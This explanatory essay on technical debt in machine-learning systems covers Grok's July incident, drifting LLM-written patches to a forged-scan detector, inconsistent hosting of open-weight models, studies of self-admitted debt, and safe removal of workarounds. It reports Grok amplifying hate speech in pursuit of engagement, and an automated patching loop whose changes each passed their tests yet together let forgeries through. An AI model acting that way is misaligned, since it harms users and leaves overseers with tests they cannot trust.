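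According to xAI, an update to code upstream of Grok went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added deprecated instructions to the text that governed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI stopped the bot from replying.

The company's engineers then tested different versions of the instructions and identified three lines as responsible. The first told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, the second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The last two might only have made Grok friendlier in an ordinary thread, but xAI found that in a thread full of hate speech they led Grok to put engagement above its other values and reinforce the hatred. The company removed the old code, reorganised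 the system and published the new prompt.

This explanation may be incomplete. Engadget reports that some of the offensive posts were unprovoked, and a rule about matching a user's tone does not explain those well. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a PolitiFact article published before xAI's statement, points to xAI's update of Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, which told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably played a part.

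Several of these causes could have acted together. If xAI's tests were sound, the three lines mattered for this model in this system, but they might have had a different effect on a model with different training, or without the other instructions Grok was following at the time.

### Seven changes that passed their tests

An experiment with a detector of forged medical scans shows in more detail how patches can interact. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) kept the detector's weights fixed and let a language model write patches around it. In each of 20 rounds, the detector judged 40 labelled scans. The language model then examined the mistakes and proposed notes for the detector's prompt, new general instructions, or small programs to measure image features. One typical note warned that the shape of the diaphragm in a chest X-ray is not enough to indicate a forgery.

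To pass, a proposal could not lower the number of correct answers on that round's scans, and it could lose at most one correct answer on 100 separate scans. In the tenth round of one run, seven proposals passed: three notes, a rewrite of the general instructions, and three changes to the measuring programs. None of them lowered the score on the separate scans. The system adopted all seven, and the detector became far more likely to accept a scan as real.

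| Detector | Real scans accepted | Forged scans caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60% | 99% | 79.5% |
| After all 20 rounds of this run | 94% | 72% | 83.0% |

The unmodified detector missed 1 forgery in 100, and the patched detector missed 28 in 100. Overall accuracy still rose by 3.5 points because the patched detector raised far fewer false alarms. Some hospitals might prefer this trade-off, but nobody had chosen it, and a team that monitored only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement.

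Tests of single changes can miss this if the detector works like a threshold. Suppose it flags a scan as forged when the evidence exceeds a certain level, and most forgeries exceed that level by 0.6. A note that reduces the evidence by 0.1 changes no verdict on these scans, so it passes the test. Seven such notes together reduce the evidence by 0.7, and the detector then accepts most of the forgeries. The notes were also likely to push in the same direction, because they came from the detector's mistakes, which at the start were nearly all false alarms.

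Ten more rounds did not restore the balance. Chen and Feng report that the system scored close to zero on the separate scans with or without each new proposal. Because a proposal could hardly lower a score that was already near zero, this part of the test no longer rejected anything. They do not explain how a detector that was right about 83% of the test scans could be wrong about nearly all the separate ones. This mismatch may point to a fault in the testing software.

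The main evidence that the seven changes interacted is the timing of the shift. Other runs ended with a similar balance. One of them repeated an otherwise successful setup with different training scans, and it accepted 82% of real scans and caught 67% of forgeries. The drift may therefore be a general risk of patching a detector in response to its own mistakes, and making several changes at once may only make the drift sudden.

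Chen and Feng responded with a check that applies all of a round's accepted changes together and cancels them if the detector's accuracy on either real or forged scans falls by more than 25 percentage points. In 40 rounds, it never wrongly cancelled a batch. In another run, a separate bug put two arguments in the wrong order, which made every comparison a tie and let every proposal pass. That run ended at 69.5%, compared with 87.0% for the same setup with a working test. The difference is probably exaggerated, because two repeats with a working test reached only 76.5% and 74.5%.

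### One model on different hosts

In most of these cases, the companies ran their own models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many companies can offer nominally the same model, each with its own software and workarounds.

Hosted language models often produce different results from the published weights. *Model Equality Testing*, a study by Gao and colleagues, compared hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the published weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that a third of the services it audited deviated from the reference. Artificial Analysis (2026), which now scores hosts against its own installation of the official weights, reports that hosts compress weights to fewer bits, write their own routines for the chips and sometimes introduce bugs.

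*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) presents a statistical test that compares answers from a suspect service with answers from a trusted one. Changes to the settings could make a service fail the test even when it was running the right model, so a failure does not prove that the host has secretly substituted a cheaper one.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much serving software alone can change a model's test scores. They ran five open models with five popular serving programs and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, chosen settings and hardware the same. The largest difference was 16.6 percentage points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of them with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

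Two hidden defaults accounted for much of the gap. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts the researchers had already formatted. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, a common patch for models that get stuck repeating themselves. The table shows the effect on GSM8K of undoing each default separately.

| Measurement, in percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
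|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of Ollama against the reference | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| Gain from removing the extra marker | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Gain from switching off the repetition penalty | 1.7 | 11.7 |

The DeepSeek model's two gains add up to more than its shortfall, so the two defaults probably interfere with each other. Neither default hurt Qwen3 4B's performance, and a developer who tested only that model would have found both harmless.

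A repetition penalty, a patch that stops a chatbot from repeating a phrase, can spoil arithmetic, where the model has to repeat numbers. The penalty typically divides the score of any token that has already appeared, if that score is positive. Suppose the next step of a calculation needs the number 48, which was in the question. Its score is 10, and the wrong answer, 46, has a score of 9.5 and has not appeared before. Dividing 10 by 1.1 gives 9.1, so the program writes 46.

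After Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults, smaller differences remained because the programs add and round numbers differently. These differences did not consistently help or harm any model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that rounding has a larger effect on models that reason at length. A small difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows. Pape and colleagues also found that the share of harmful requests that got past one model's safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. They tested programs that people run themselves, not commercial services, which may add further differences.

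### Workarounds that do not come with the weights

A company that publishes a model may also depend on workarounds in its own service that other hosts do not have. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used serving program. The test used about 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool, such as a search engine. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones, while the first attempt with vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

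The vLLM engineer found three faults where the model met the software:

- For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those formatting options that the model's code listed by name. One option was not on the list, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model often continued the text instead of calling a tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a more complicated data structure. Kimi's formatting code expected plain text and copied the structure into the prompt as if someone had typed it.
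- If earlier messages contained tool calls labelled in another system's style, the model sometimes imitated that style. vLLM then could not read the label and discarded an otherwise valid call.

The third fault did not affect Moonshot's service, because the service renames all the old labels before they reach the model. The renaming is effective, but it is a kludge because the model still tends to imitate unfamiliar labels. vLLM lacked the renaming step, and anyone who downloaded only the weights would have lacked it too.

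After Moonshot corrected its formatting code, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid tool calls (the article gives both 971 and 1,007). About 318 were still invalid, mostly because the model called tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from writing the name of any tool missing from the current request. The official service's near-perfect record was therefore partly due to the software around the model.

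Moonshot later found similar problems more widely. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which the company released with Kimi K2.6, reports that many of the strange test scores users reported came from incorrect settings, such as the wrong temperature. Moonshot made its own service enforce the correct settings, then tested other companies' services and found "widespread" differences from its own. Moonshot competes with those companies, so it has a motive to stress their failings, but it also published most of its tests. The tests include long mathematics problems because faults in compressed weights or in the storage of earlier calculations may not show up in short answers. The company also works with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix faults at their source.

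Customers cannot easily see any of this when they choose a host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined hosted open models in late 2025 and found that listed prices varied less than speed, maximum text length and error handling. They did not measure answer quality, and they work for a company whose service compares such hosts.

Some customers leave the choice of host to a routing service, which passes a request for a named model to one of several companies. Social scientists who use language models to classify text often follow the advice to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero, so that others can reproduce their results. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie tested this advice by classifying sentences from British election manifestos through the routing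 service OpenRouter. They conclude that the advice is not sufficient, because requests for the same model can go to different hosts.

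## How common the debt is and whether it causes failures

The goblins, the dropped tokens and Power Peg all became public because something had gone wrong. They prove that kludges can do harm, but they don't show how many kludges exist or how many never cause trouble. To find out, researchers have mostly counted the shortcuts that programmers admit to in their own code.

### Shortcuts that programmers admit

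Programmers leave notes for colleagues in their code, called comments, which the computer ignores. Some comments, such as "TODO make this code simpler", admit a shortcut, and researchers call these self-admitted technical debt. To measure it, they collect every comment in a project and calculate the share that a text classifier flags as admissions. The classifier can flag admissions that lack words like "TODO", such as a remark that 300 rounds of training seem good enough.

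*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare 318 machine-learning projects on GitHub with 318 other projects, all written in Python. It left out libraries, copies of other projects, and anything with fewer than five Python files or no more than a month of history. The classifier flagged 1.87% of about 424,000 comments in the machine-learning projects and 0.93% of about 1.5 million in the others. Within machine learning, the share ranged from 1.6% for audio software to 3.2% for self-driving cars.

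The researchers then read 611 of the flagged comments from the machine-learning projects. About 40% either contained no admission of debt or were too vague to classify. Of the rest, 36% concerned missing or unfinished features, 12% concerned settings that the programmer was unsure about, and only 9% described workarounds. Most admitted debt is therefore not a kludge, so twice as much debt doesn't necessarily mean twice as many kludges.

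The classifier's mistakes could also distort the comparison, because nobody read the flagged comments from the other 318 projects. In the worst case, only 60% of the comments flagged in machine-learning projects really admit debt, while all of those flagged in the other projects do. The shares would then be 1.12% for machine learning and 0.93% for the others, a difference of only about a fifth.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to people constantly rewriting machine-learning code to try new ideas. They conclude that the difference remains after controlling for how much code changes, how complex it is and how many files change at once. But they examined these factors one at a time, and code changed more both in machine-learning projects and in files with admitted debt. Frequent rewriting could therefore still explain much of the difference.

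### A smaller gap in newer data

Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the study in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, using 159 projects of each kind and adding a third group, software built around large language models since November 2022. They took the machine-learning projects from the earlier sample and used the latest version of each project's code.

| Projects | Comments | Share flagged | Median time to first admission | Median survival of an admission |
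|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model software | 502,592 | 3.95% | 492 days | 553 days |
| Other machine learning | 153,602 | 4.10% | 204 days | 401 days |
| Ordinary software | 120,791 | 3.23% | 1,005 days | 776 days |

Machine-learning projects now had only 1.27 times as much admitted debt as ordinary software. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that this is because the field has matured and has better standard tools. They may be right, but the share for ordinary software was also more than three times what Bhatia and colleagues had found with essentially the same classifier. The choice of projects or the way of counting comments seems to affect the result more than the kind of software does.

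A gap this small could also come from classifier errors alone. When the researchers read 377 flagged comments from the language-model projects, 44% were false alarms. Nobody checked the ordinary projects by hand, but if 56% of the flags were correct in machine-learning projects and 71% in ordinary ones, the true share would be about 2.3% in both.

Of the 377 comments, 143 were genuine and clear enough to classify. About nine described workarounds for faults or gaps in other people's model software, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into tokens). Another 16 or so marked code that had to wait for an update to an outside library. These resemble vLLM's trouble with Kimi K2, where the fault was in the interaction between two organisations' programs. Admissions were most common in code for deploying and monitoring models, at 30%, and for their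 initial training, at 23%. In the older projects, Bhatia and colleagues had found most of them in the code that builds models and prepares data. Neither study adjusts for how much code each stage contains.

### How long the shortcuts last

Measuring how long a shortcut survives is awkward because many are still there when the study ends. Both studies use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which allows for this. The estimated share of shortcuts that survive beyond time $t$ is

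$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number that programmers remove at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still present and under observation just before.

Suppose a study follows ten shortcuts. Engineers remove one after 100 days, the records of four others end at 200 days with the shortcuts still in place, and engineers remove one of the remaining five after 300 days. The estimated share that survives beyond 300 days is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The median lifetime of the two removed shortcuts is only 200 days, so anyone who looked only at removals would think that shortcuts disappear quickly.

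This probably explains an apparent contradiction in the results of Bhatia and colleagues. They report that the median shortcut disappeared after 1.1 years in machine-learning projects and 4.1 years in others, but also that 89% of shortcuts in machine-learning projects and 94% in others survived beyond two years. Both can be true if the medians include only the shortcuts that somebody removed. The medians are also almost the same as the projects' median lifetimes, 1.15 and 4.16 years, so they are poor evidence that machine-learning teams clean up faster. In 52% of the removals in machine-learning projects, the programmer deleted the whole file.

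Selvanayagam and colleagues found that programmers eventually removed about half of all admissions but fewer than 5% of those that were the first in their file. They conclude that early shortcuts become almost permanent, but their figures for ordinary software cast doubt on this. Removing 55.8% of 14,805 admissions means about 8,260 removals. Only 432 of these were the first in a file, so more than 7,800 would have to come from the 4,446 later admissions, which is impossible. The two rates must measure different things, and the contrast between early and late shortcuts could be partly an artefact.

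A smaller study looked at shortcuts specific to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Recupito, De Martino and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, traced 185 admissions of such shortcuts in 40 projects back to the changes that introduced them. Programmers added 81 in the first quarter of a project's changes, 98 in the middle half and six in the last quarter. Admissions about hardware and training had been in the code longest, some for years.

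The sample contained only admissions that were still in the code, so it cannot show how many shortcuts programmers remove or how quickly. The paper describes problems with pipelines and outside libraries as "resolved more quickly", but none of the 185 had been resolved, and the pipeline and library shortcuts had only been in the code for less time.

### Candour and debt

A shortcut gets a comment only if a programmer notices it and chooses to mention it. If two teams each take ten shortcuts, and one comments on all ten and the other on only two, the first team will appear to have five times as much debt. It may well be the better team, since its comments show colleagues what to fix. Deleting a comment also counts as removing the debt, even if the shortcut stays.

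Comments are especially likely to miss problems specific to machine learning. A model's owners can't write a "TODO" about an undeclared consumer, because they don't know it exists. A feedback loop or an out-of-date feature may have no line of code to comment on. Bhatia and colleagues exclude debt in data and trained models from their count for this reason, so the true difference between machine learning and ordinary software could be larger or smaller than they found.

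The study's data allow one rough check that does not depend on developers admitting to shortcuts. Relative to the amount of code, complexity (the number of possible paths through the code) was lower in the machine-learning projects than in the others. A simple script can still contain a terrible kludge, but this result does not support the idea that machine-learning code is generally in worse condition. A better check would have experienced reviewers look for shortcuts in code with the comments removed, then compare their findings with the shortcuts developers admitted in those comments.

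Counts of admitted debt will be harder to interpret as AI writes more of the code. Anthropic once instructed Claude Code to write almost no comments, and a program written under that rule would show almost no admitted debt, however many shortcuts it contained. None of the three studies separates AI-written code from human-written code, so readers cannot tell from their counts which has more debt or more defects. The new group in the 2026 comparison is software that uses a language model, which was not necessarily written by one.

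### New names for debt

Other researchers have focused on classifying debt. In *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies of what they call algorithm debt. A team takes on this debt when it knowingly uses an inefficient method to save time and later finds that the system is slow, expensive to expand or less accurate. The researchers classify an inefficiency the team did not know about as an ordinary flaw.

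The best-supported number in this area comes from an earlier count that the survey cites. Algorithm debt made up between 5.6% and 20.7% of the debt that developers admitted in the comments of seven deep-learning frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. This shows that framework developers often admit to using inefficient methods, but the count does not measure how much speed or accuracy users lose. The survey also lists nine warning signs of algorithm debt drawn from the literature, but the list does not show whether systems with more of these signs perform worse.

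The evidence is thinner for agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks using other software. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 known kinds of AI debt and works out from theory how each might appear in a system of agents. For example, glue code might make the coordination between agents fragile, and poor data might corrupt an agent's long-term memory. These hypotheses are plausible, and the July 2026 review of Claude Code's prompt shows that agents do accumulate old instructions. But the paper does not count how often the 31 debts occur or compare agents that have them with agents that don't.

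### What Google's outages had in common

Another approach is to start with failures and look for their causes. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) did this for one of the largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines at Google, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They classified each outage by whether it involved machine learning and whether it involved distributed computing, which spreads work over many machines. Most outages had more to do with the distributed nature of the pipeline than with machine learning.

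According to their colleague McGlohon, about 30% of the failures were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. The original review treated these as two separate questions, so one outage could count under both, and the figures can't be added to conclude that the remaining 30% had some third kind of cause. Underwood describes a possible example of this overlap in an interview for Blameless' *Resilience in Action E6*. If too many machines train one model at once, they work from out-of-date copies of it. Each then corrects errors that others have already corrected, and the model swings back and forth around the right answer without settling.

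Neither question concerns debt. If an old workaround in a file-copying program stopped the pipeline, the failure would count as unrelated to machine learning, just as a power cut would. The review supports the view that most failures of a learning system begin outside the model, but it cannot show how many began with a kludge.

Silent failures are also likely to be missing, because someone has to notice an outage before anyone can review it. In the same interview, Underwood imagines a model for detecting payment fraud that doesn't receive the records of which payments failed and which customers had committed fraud before. It would find hardly any fraud, and its owners would probably think everything was fine. The engineers who run the pipeline might not notice either. Underwood mentions a team of 12 or 13 people that looks after thousands of models for hundreds of other teams, too many for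 the team to know what each one is for.

Counting such cases might not raise the share of failures inherent to machine learning. Underwood (2021) observes in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, a decline in its quality often comes from a stalled pipeline, a lack of computing resources or a wrong setting in the live system.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. The services included Azure OpenAI, through which companies use OpenAI's models. The researchers compared hundreds of thousands of these incidents with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services, but analysed causes and remedies only for high-severity incidents. The paper reports times in an undisclosed unit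 because Microsoft does not publish the real figures.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitoring software | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that software reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Serious incidents that engineers ended with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |
| Average time to end an incident | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

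Monitoring missed more real problems and raised more false alarms for the AI services than for other services. One reason is that many of the AI services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Another is that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. A monitor that counts failed requests, for example, cannot detect that a model has started producing nonsense.

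The main symptom in 49.8% of the serious incidents was poor performance, such as slow responses or failed requests. Another 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or the resources it needed. The remaining 14.5% were invalid answers, where the service returned a result without an error but the answer was bad or a safety filter had malfunctioned. This last figure is the closest to a count of silent failures, but it is almost certainly too low, because someone had to notice the bad answers, report them, and persuade Microsoft that the problem was serious. Bajaj's figure of 53% is probably too high.

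Chen and colleagues assign each incident one main cause: infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), bugs in code (21.5%), customer mistakes (14.1%) or operator mistakes (12.7%). Debt is not a category. Knight Capital's loss would probably count as an operator mistake or a bug. Either label would be correct but would not show that Knight had kept dead code for nine years.

The study has more evidence on how incidents create kludges. It describes an improvised fix as a set of steps for one particular situation that relieves the symptom first. For example, when one customer's requests overloaded a service, engineers temporarily limited how many that customer could send. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all serious incidents by changing code, because writing and releasing a correction takes longer than undoing a recent change. They may have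 fixed the bugs afterwards. The study does not track how many temporary fixes remained or whether any caused a later incident.

### Occurring together and causing

In individual cases, the evidence that kludges cause failures is strong. Pape and colleagues tested Ollama's repetition penalty, and Anthropic tested the word limit in Claude Code's prompt, by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

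These studies don't show whether systems with more debt fail more often, or by how much. The studies of comments count debt without recording failures, and the studies at Google and Microsoft classify failures without measuring debt. Even a study that measured both could mislead, because other factors affect both. Suppose a company has 200 components, and engineers change half of them every week and rarely touch the rest. If the frequently changed components are more likely to contain debt and also more likely to fail, then components with debt will fail more often overall, even if debt has no effect on failure.

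| Components | Number | Number that fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, with debt | 80 | 16 |
| Busy, without debt | 20 | 4 |
| Quiet, with debt | 20 | 1 |
| Quiet, without debt | 80 | 4 |

Whether or not they have debt, 20% of busy components and 5% of quiet ones fail, so removing every shortcut would prevent no failures. But 17 of the 100 components with debt fail, compared with 8 of the 100 without, because more of those with debt are busy. A survey that compared only these totals would make debt appear to about double the risk.

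Frequent change could plausibly be such a common cause, since Bhatia and colleagues found that files with admitted debt change more often, and they cite earlier research linking frequent change to bugs. Poor organisation is another candidate. *How Do Community Smells Influence Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Projects?* examines 155 machine-learning systems for a relationship between admitted debt and poor working practices within teams. A team whose members don't talk to each other might take more shortcuts and also release more faulty changes, without the shortcuts causing the faults.

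Failures can also cause debt. Recupito and colleagues could classify the changes that introduced 181 of the admissions they studied, and 55 of these changes were bug fixes, so in those cases the fault came before the debt. Microsoft's engineers likewise improvise because a service has already failed. A component with a long history of trouble will therefore collect patches even if the patches are harmless. Part of the association is also true by definition, because 8% of the admissions that Bhatia and colleagues classified were known defects. Researchers who counted these as debt and then looked for defects would be sure to find some.

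### A study that could tell

The most convincing test would be an experiment in which a company chooses at random which kludges to repair first. Reviewers would first list the known kludges in many systems, checking code, settings and data pipelines as well as comments. They would then pair systems of similar age, use, rate of change and past failures, and toss a coin to decide which system in each pair is repaired now and which a year later. Frequent change or poor organisation would then affect both groups about equally.

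The experiment has to compare whole systems rather than single patches, because removing one patch can disturb others that depend on it. Engineers should spend as much time studying the systems still awaiting repair as they spend on the ones they repair. Otherwise, any benefit might come from reading the code closely and noticing unrelated bugs, not from the repair. Failures in the first few weeks after a repair should be counted separately, because removing a workaround can expose a hidden fault, as it did at Anthropic.

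Outage records would not be enough to measure the result, because they miss silent failures. Each week, assessors who do not know which systems have been repaired could grade a random sample of answers from every system. This would catch silent failures equally well in repaired and unrepaired systems, whereas complaints and alarms might be more common in whichever systems people were watching more closely.

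Such an experiment would have to be large. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of systems that fail in a year without and with repairs, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, the company would need about 430 systems in each group. Careful pairing could reduce this number somewhat, and counting small declines in quality as well as failures would reduce it further. Even so, only a very large company, or several companies together, could run the study.

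A smaller team could follow the same systems over several years and record each shortcut when someone adds it, along with the reason. It could then compare failure rates before and after each shortcut, leaving out those that engineers added in response to a failure. This would control for lasting differences between teams, but not for a tight deadline that causes both a shortcut and a careless release in the same week.

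## Finding and removing a workaround safely

Without such a study, a team has to judge each workaround on its own. Removing a workaround can do harm even after the original fault is repaired, as Anthropic found when it removed its December patch, which had been masking a second fault. Careful removal takes several steps, because each catches mistakes the others miss.

### Recording what the patch is for

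The record of a workaround should give the symptom, an input that triggers it, the suspected cause, an owner, and the condition for removing the patch. This helps keep engineers from forgetting the workaround, which is how Power Peg stayed on Knight Capital's servers for nine years. Unrecorded workarounds are harder to find. Engineers can search for comments such as "TODO", special cases in the configuration, and prompt lines that address one model's behavior. They can also remove lines one at a time and measure the effect, which is how Anthropic caught the word limit in Claude Code's prompt.

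A condition for removing a workaround is often more useful than a date, because the repair may depend on someone else. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check software for training language models. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. The causes of 27 were in libraries that the frameworks depend on, so a team using those frameworks might need a workaround until a library's owners release a fix. To detect the fix, the team can use an automated test that runs the triggering input without the workaround and passes only if the fault appears. When an update fixes the fault, the test fails, and the team knows it can try removing the workaround.

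### Reproducing the original fault

Before changing anything, engineers should switch the patch off in a test system and reproduce the fault. This catches wrong diagnoses. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers resolved 70 silent errors in vLLM and a similar serving program, SGLang. In over 60% of cases, the developers switched settings on and off or built a minimal example of the fault. In about half, they compared the results with those of another program. One fault in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30%. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding that vLLM was misusing the mechanism that limits how far back the model looks in a text.

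A small reproduction can also rule out possible causes. Wen and colleagues describe a training run on eight machines that ran out of memory. A test on one machine reproduced the error in about three minutes, so communication between machines could not be the cause. The error came from an operation whose memory use grew too fast with text length.

If the fault does not reappear, someone may have fixed it, or the test may not match the original conditions. Anthropic's second fault, for example, appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers can check which explanation is right by running the same test on the old version of the software, where the fault should still appear if the test is valid.

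### Testing with and without the patch

Once a repair is ready, there are four combinations of repair and workaround to test. Suppose the property website now converts its supplier's areas from square feet upstream, and the team wants to delete the old rule that divides any area above 700 by 10.76. Nobody knows that a few estate agents also enter areas in square feet. The table shows whether the website gets the correct area for a 100-square-metre flat.

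| Upstream repair | Dividing rule | Flat from the supplier | Flat from one of these agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | On | Right | Right |
| No | Off | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yes | On | Right | Right |
| Yes | Off | Right | Wrong |

Without the repair or the rule, the result for the supplier's flat is wrong, which confirms that the test can detect the original fault. With the repair in place, switching off the rule should change nothing, but the result for the agent's flat becomes wrong, so the rule was hiding a second fault. A team that tested only the supplier's records would have missed the second fault, so the test should include a broad sample of ordinary inputs as well as the inputs that caused the original fault.

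Releasing the repair first and removing the patch later also makes it easier to tell their effects apart in live use. Anthropic instead did both in the same rewrite. Separate releases do not work if the patch damages repaired output, as with the 10 points subtracted from the photograph ratings. The repair and the removal then have to be released together, so the tests beforehand matter more.

### A small release and a way back

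A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users first, to catch faults that appear only with real servers and real requests. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a new model that relies on an updated operation in Google's learning software. The model works in training, but servers with the older software cannot load it. A canary release reveals this while most users still have the old model.

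Canary groups can miss slow or rare faults. Anthropic was already using them in 2025 when it missed the faults in Claude. The later caching bug in Claude Code affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, so a brief trial might not have included any. After that incident, Anthropic said it would add a "soak period" to any change that might make the model less capable, running the change for a while before wider release. It also said more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

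During the release, the team should track results separately by categories such as country, model or type of request, because an overall average can hide harm in one of them. Breck and colleagues describe a case where accuracy improves by 1% worldwide but falls by 50% in one country. One Google team they interviewed had no way to detect poor predictions confined to a single country.

Being able to roll back to the previous version limits the damage from problems the other steps miss. Breck and colleagues recommend practising rollbacks when there is no emergency, and McGlohon lists easy rollback among the ways to make a learning platform more reliable. The old version has to be safe, though. Knight's engineers made the company's losses worse by reverting to code that still contained Power Peg. Restoring an old model also does not undo the newer model's effect on the data, such as sale prices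 influenced by a wrong estimate.

Airbnb uses a similar routine to patch the weights of its language models. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht describes "micro adapters", small sets of extra weights that each correct one bug and leave the existing weights unchanged. Each adapter takes less than an hour to train on a single GPU. Before release, it must cause no regression in areas that experts have reviewed, and people check the outputs the system is most uncertain about. The adapter then goes through a canary release with automatic rollback. The whole process takes less than a day, whereas full retraining takes weeks.

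These adapters are kludges because the faulty weights stay in place, but Airbnb has rules for removing the adapters. Engineers merge those that respond to the same inputs and retrain the model when too many accumulate in one category. Adapters that no input has triggered for a set time are unloaded automatically. This last rule is risky for a patch against a rare but serious accident, which could go unused for months and still be needed. Saberidokht shows that the routine is fast but does not report how many bad patches the checks stopped, so readers cannot judge its safety from this account.

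### Checks on data and features

The most direct check on incoming data is a schema, a list of what each input should look like. For example, Breck and colleagues say an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. Software can reject values outside the range or warn when the average moves, but plausible errors get through. If the property site accepts areas from 10 to 2,000 square metres, a flat recorded as 1,076 passes. If one home in 500 has this error and homes average 100 square metres, the overall average rises by only about 2%.

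A stricter check saves the values that the live model receives and compares them with the values calculated for training on the same request, which should be identical. This would catch DoorDash's leftover entries, even though each was a plausible number. The check cannot detect a mistake that affects both sets of values in the same way.

A versioned signal, which is a frozen copy of another model's output, gives the downstream team time to remove a patch that would become harmful under the new version. It doesn't help undeclared consumers, the systems that use the model's output without its owners' knowledge.

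Removing one feature at a time underrates features that duplicate each other, such as the property site's two measurements of floor area. Breck and colleagues also suggest training models on only one or two features, which would show that either measurement is useful by itself. Prompt lines can also duplicate or offset each other. A prompt with 40 lines has 780 pairs of lines, so a team can test every line separately but probably not every pair.

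These checks come largely from a list of 28 tests that Breck and colleagues drew up from Google's experience. The tests fall into four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for each test it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for each one that runs automatically. Its final score is the lowest of the four group totals.

The researchers interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. The check for training-serving skew was among the least used, although skew had caused problems for many teams. Several teams assumed that a larger team upstream would notice any fault in their data. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand lines of its code for preparing features had no tests. But the paper doesn't compare teams' test scores with later failures, so it doesn't show how much the tests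 improve reliability.

### Rules and references during training

TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced. Monitors that watched for unusual loss or accuracy caught only two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning altogether. A normal loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a team can safely remove a patch from its training code.

When TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six similar programs, its false-alarm rate was below 2%. It typically slowed training by less than 2%, though toy programs slowed by up to 60%. False alarms are a bigger burden when the rules come from a very different program. In one such case, 48 of 100 alarms were irrelevant, although the researchers could dismiss them quickly. TrainCheck missed a run that stopped too early and a saved model with some weights missing. It also cannot monitor what happens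 inside the low-level code that runs on GPUs. It records only a fingerprint of each set of numbers, so it can detect whether two sets match but not whether the numbers are sensible.

Amazon's system compares each part of training with a trusted reference, such as the original developer's code. In one case, a framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so the swap did not change their dimensions. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell, and the run passed the test for stable training.

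Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues report, 32 were silent. Comparisons of individual parts were the first to find 29 of these, and tests of whole runs were the first to find only one. The order of the tests partly determines which one finds a problem first, but at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run tests. Those tests were still useful for crashes and stalls, and were the first to find 20 of the 29 problems that were not silent.

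### Telling a fault from rounding

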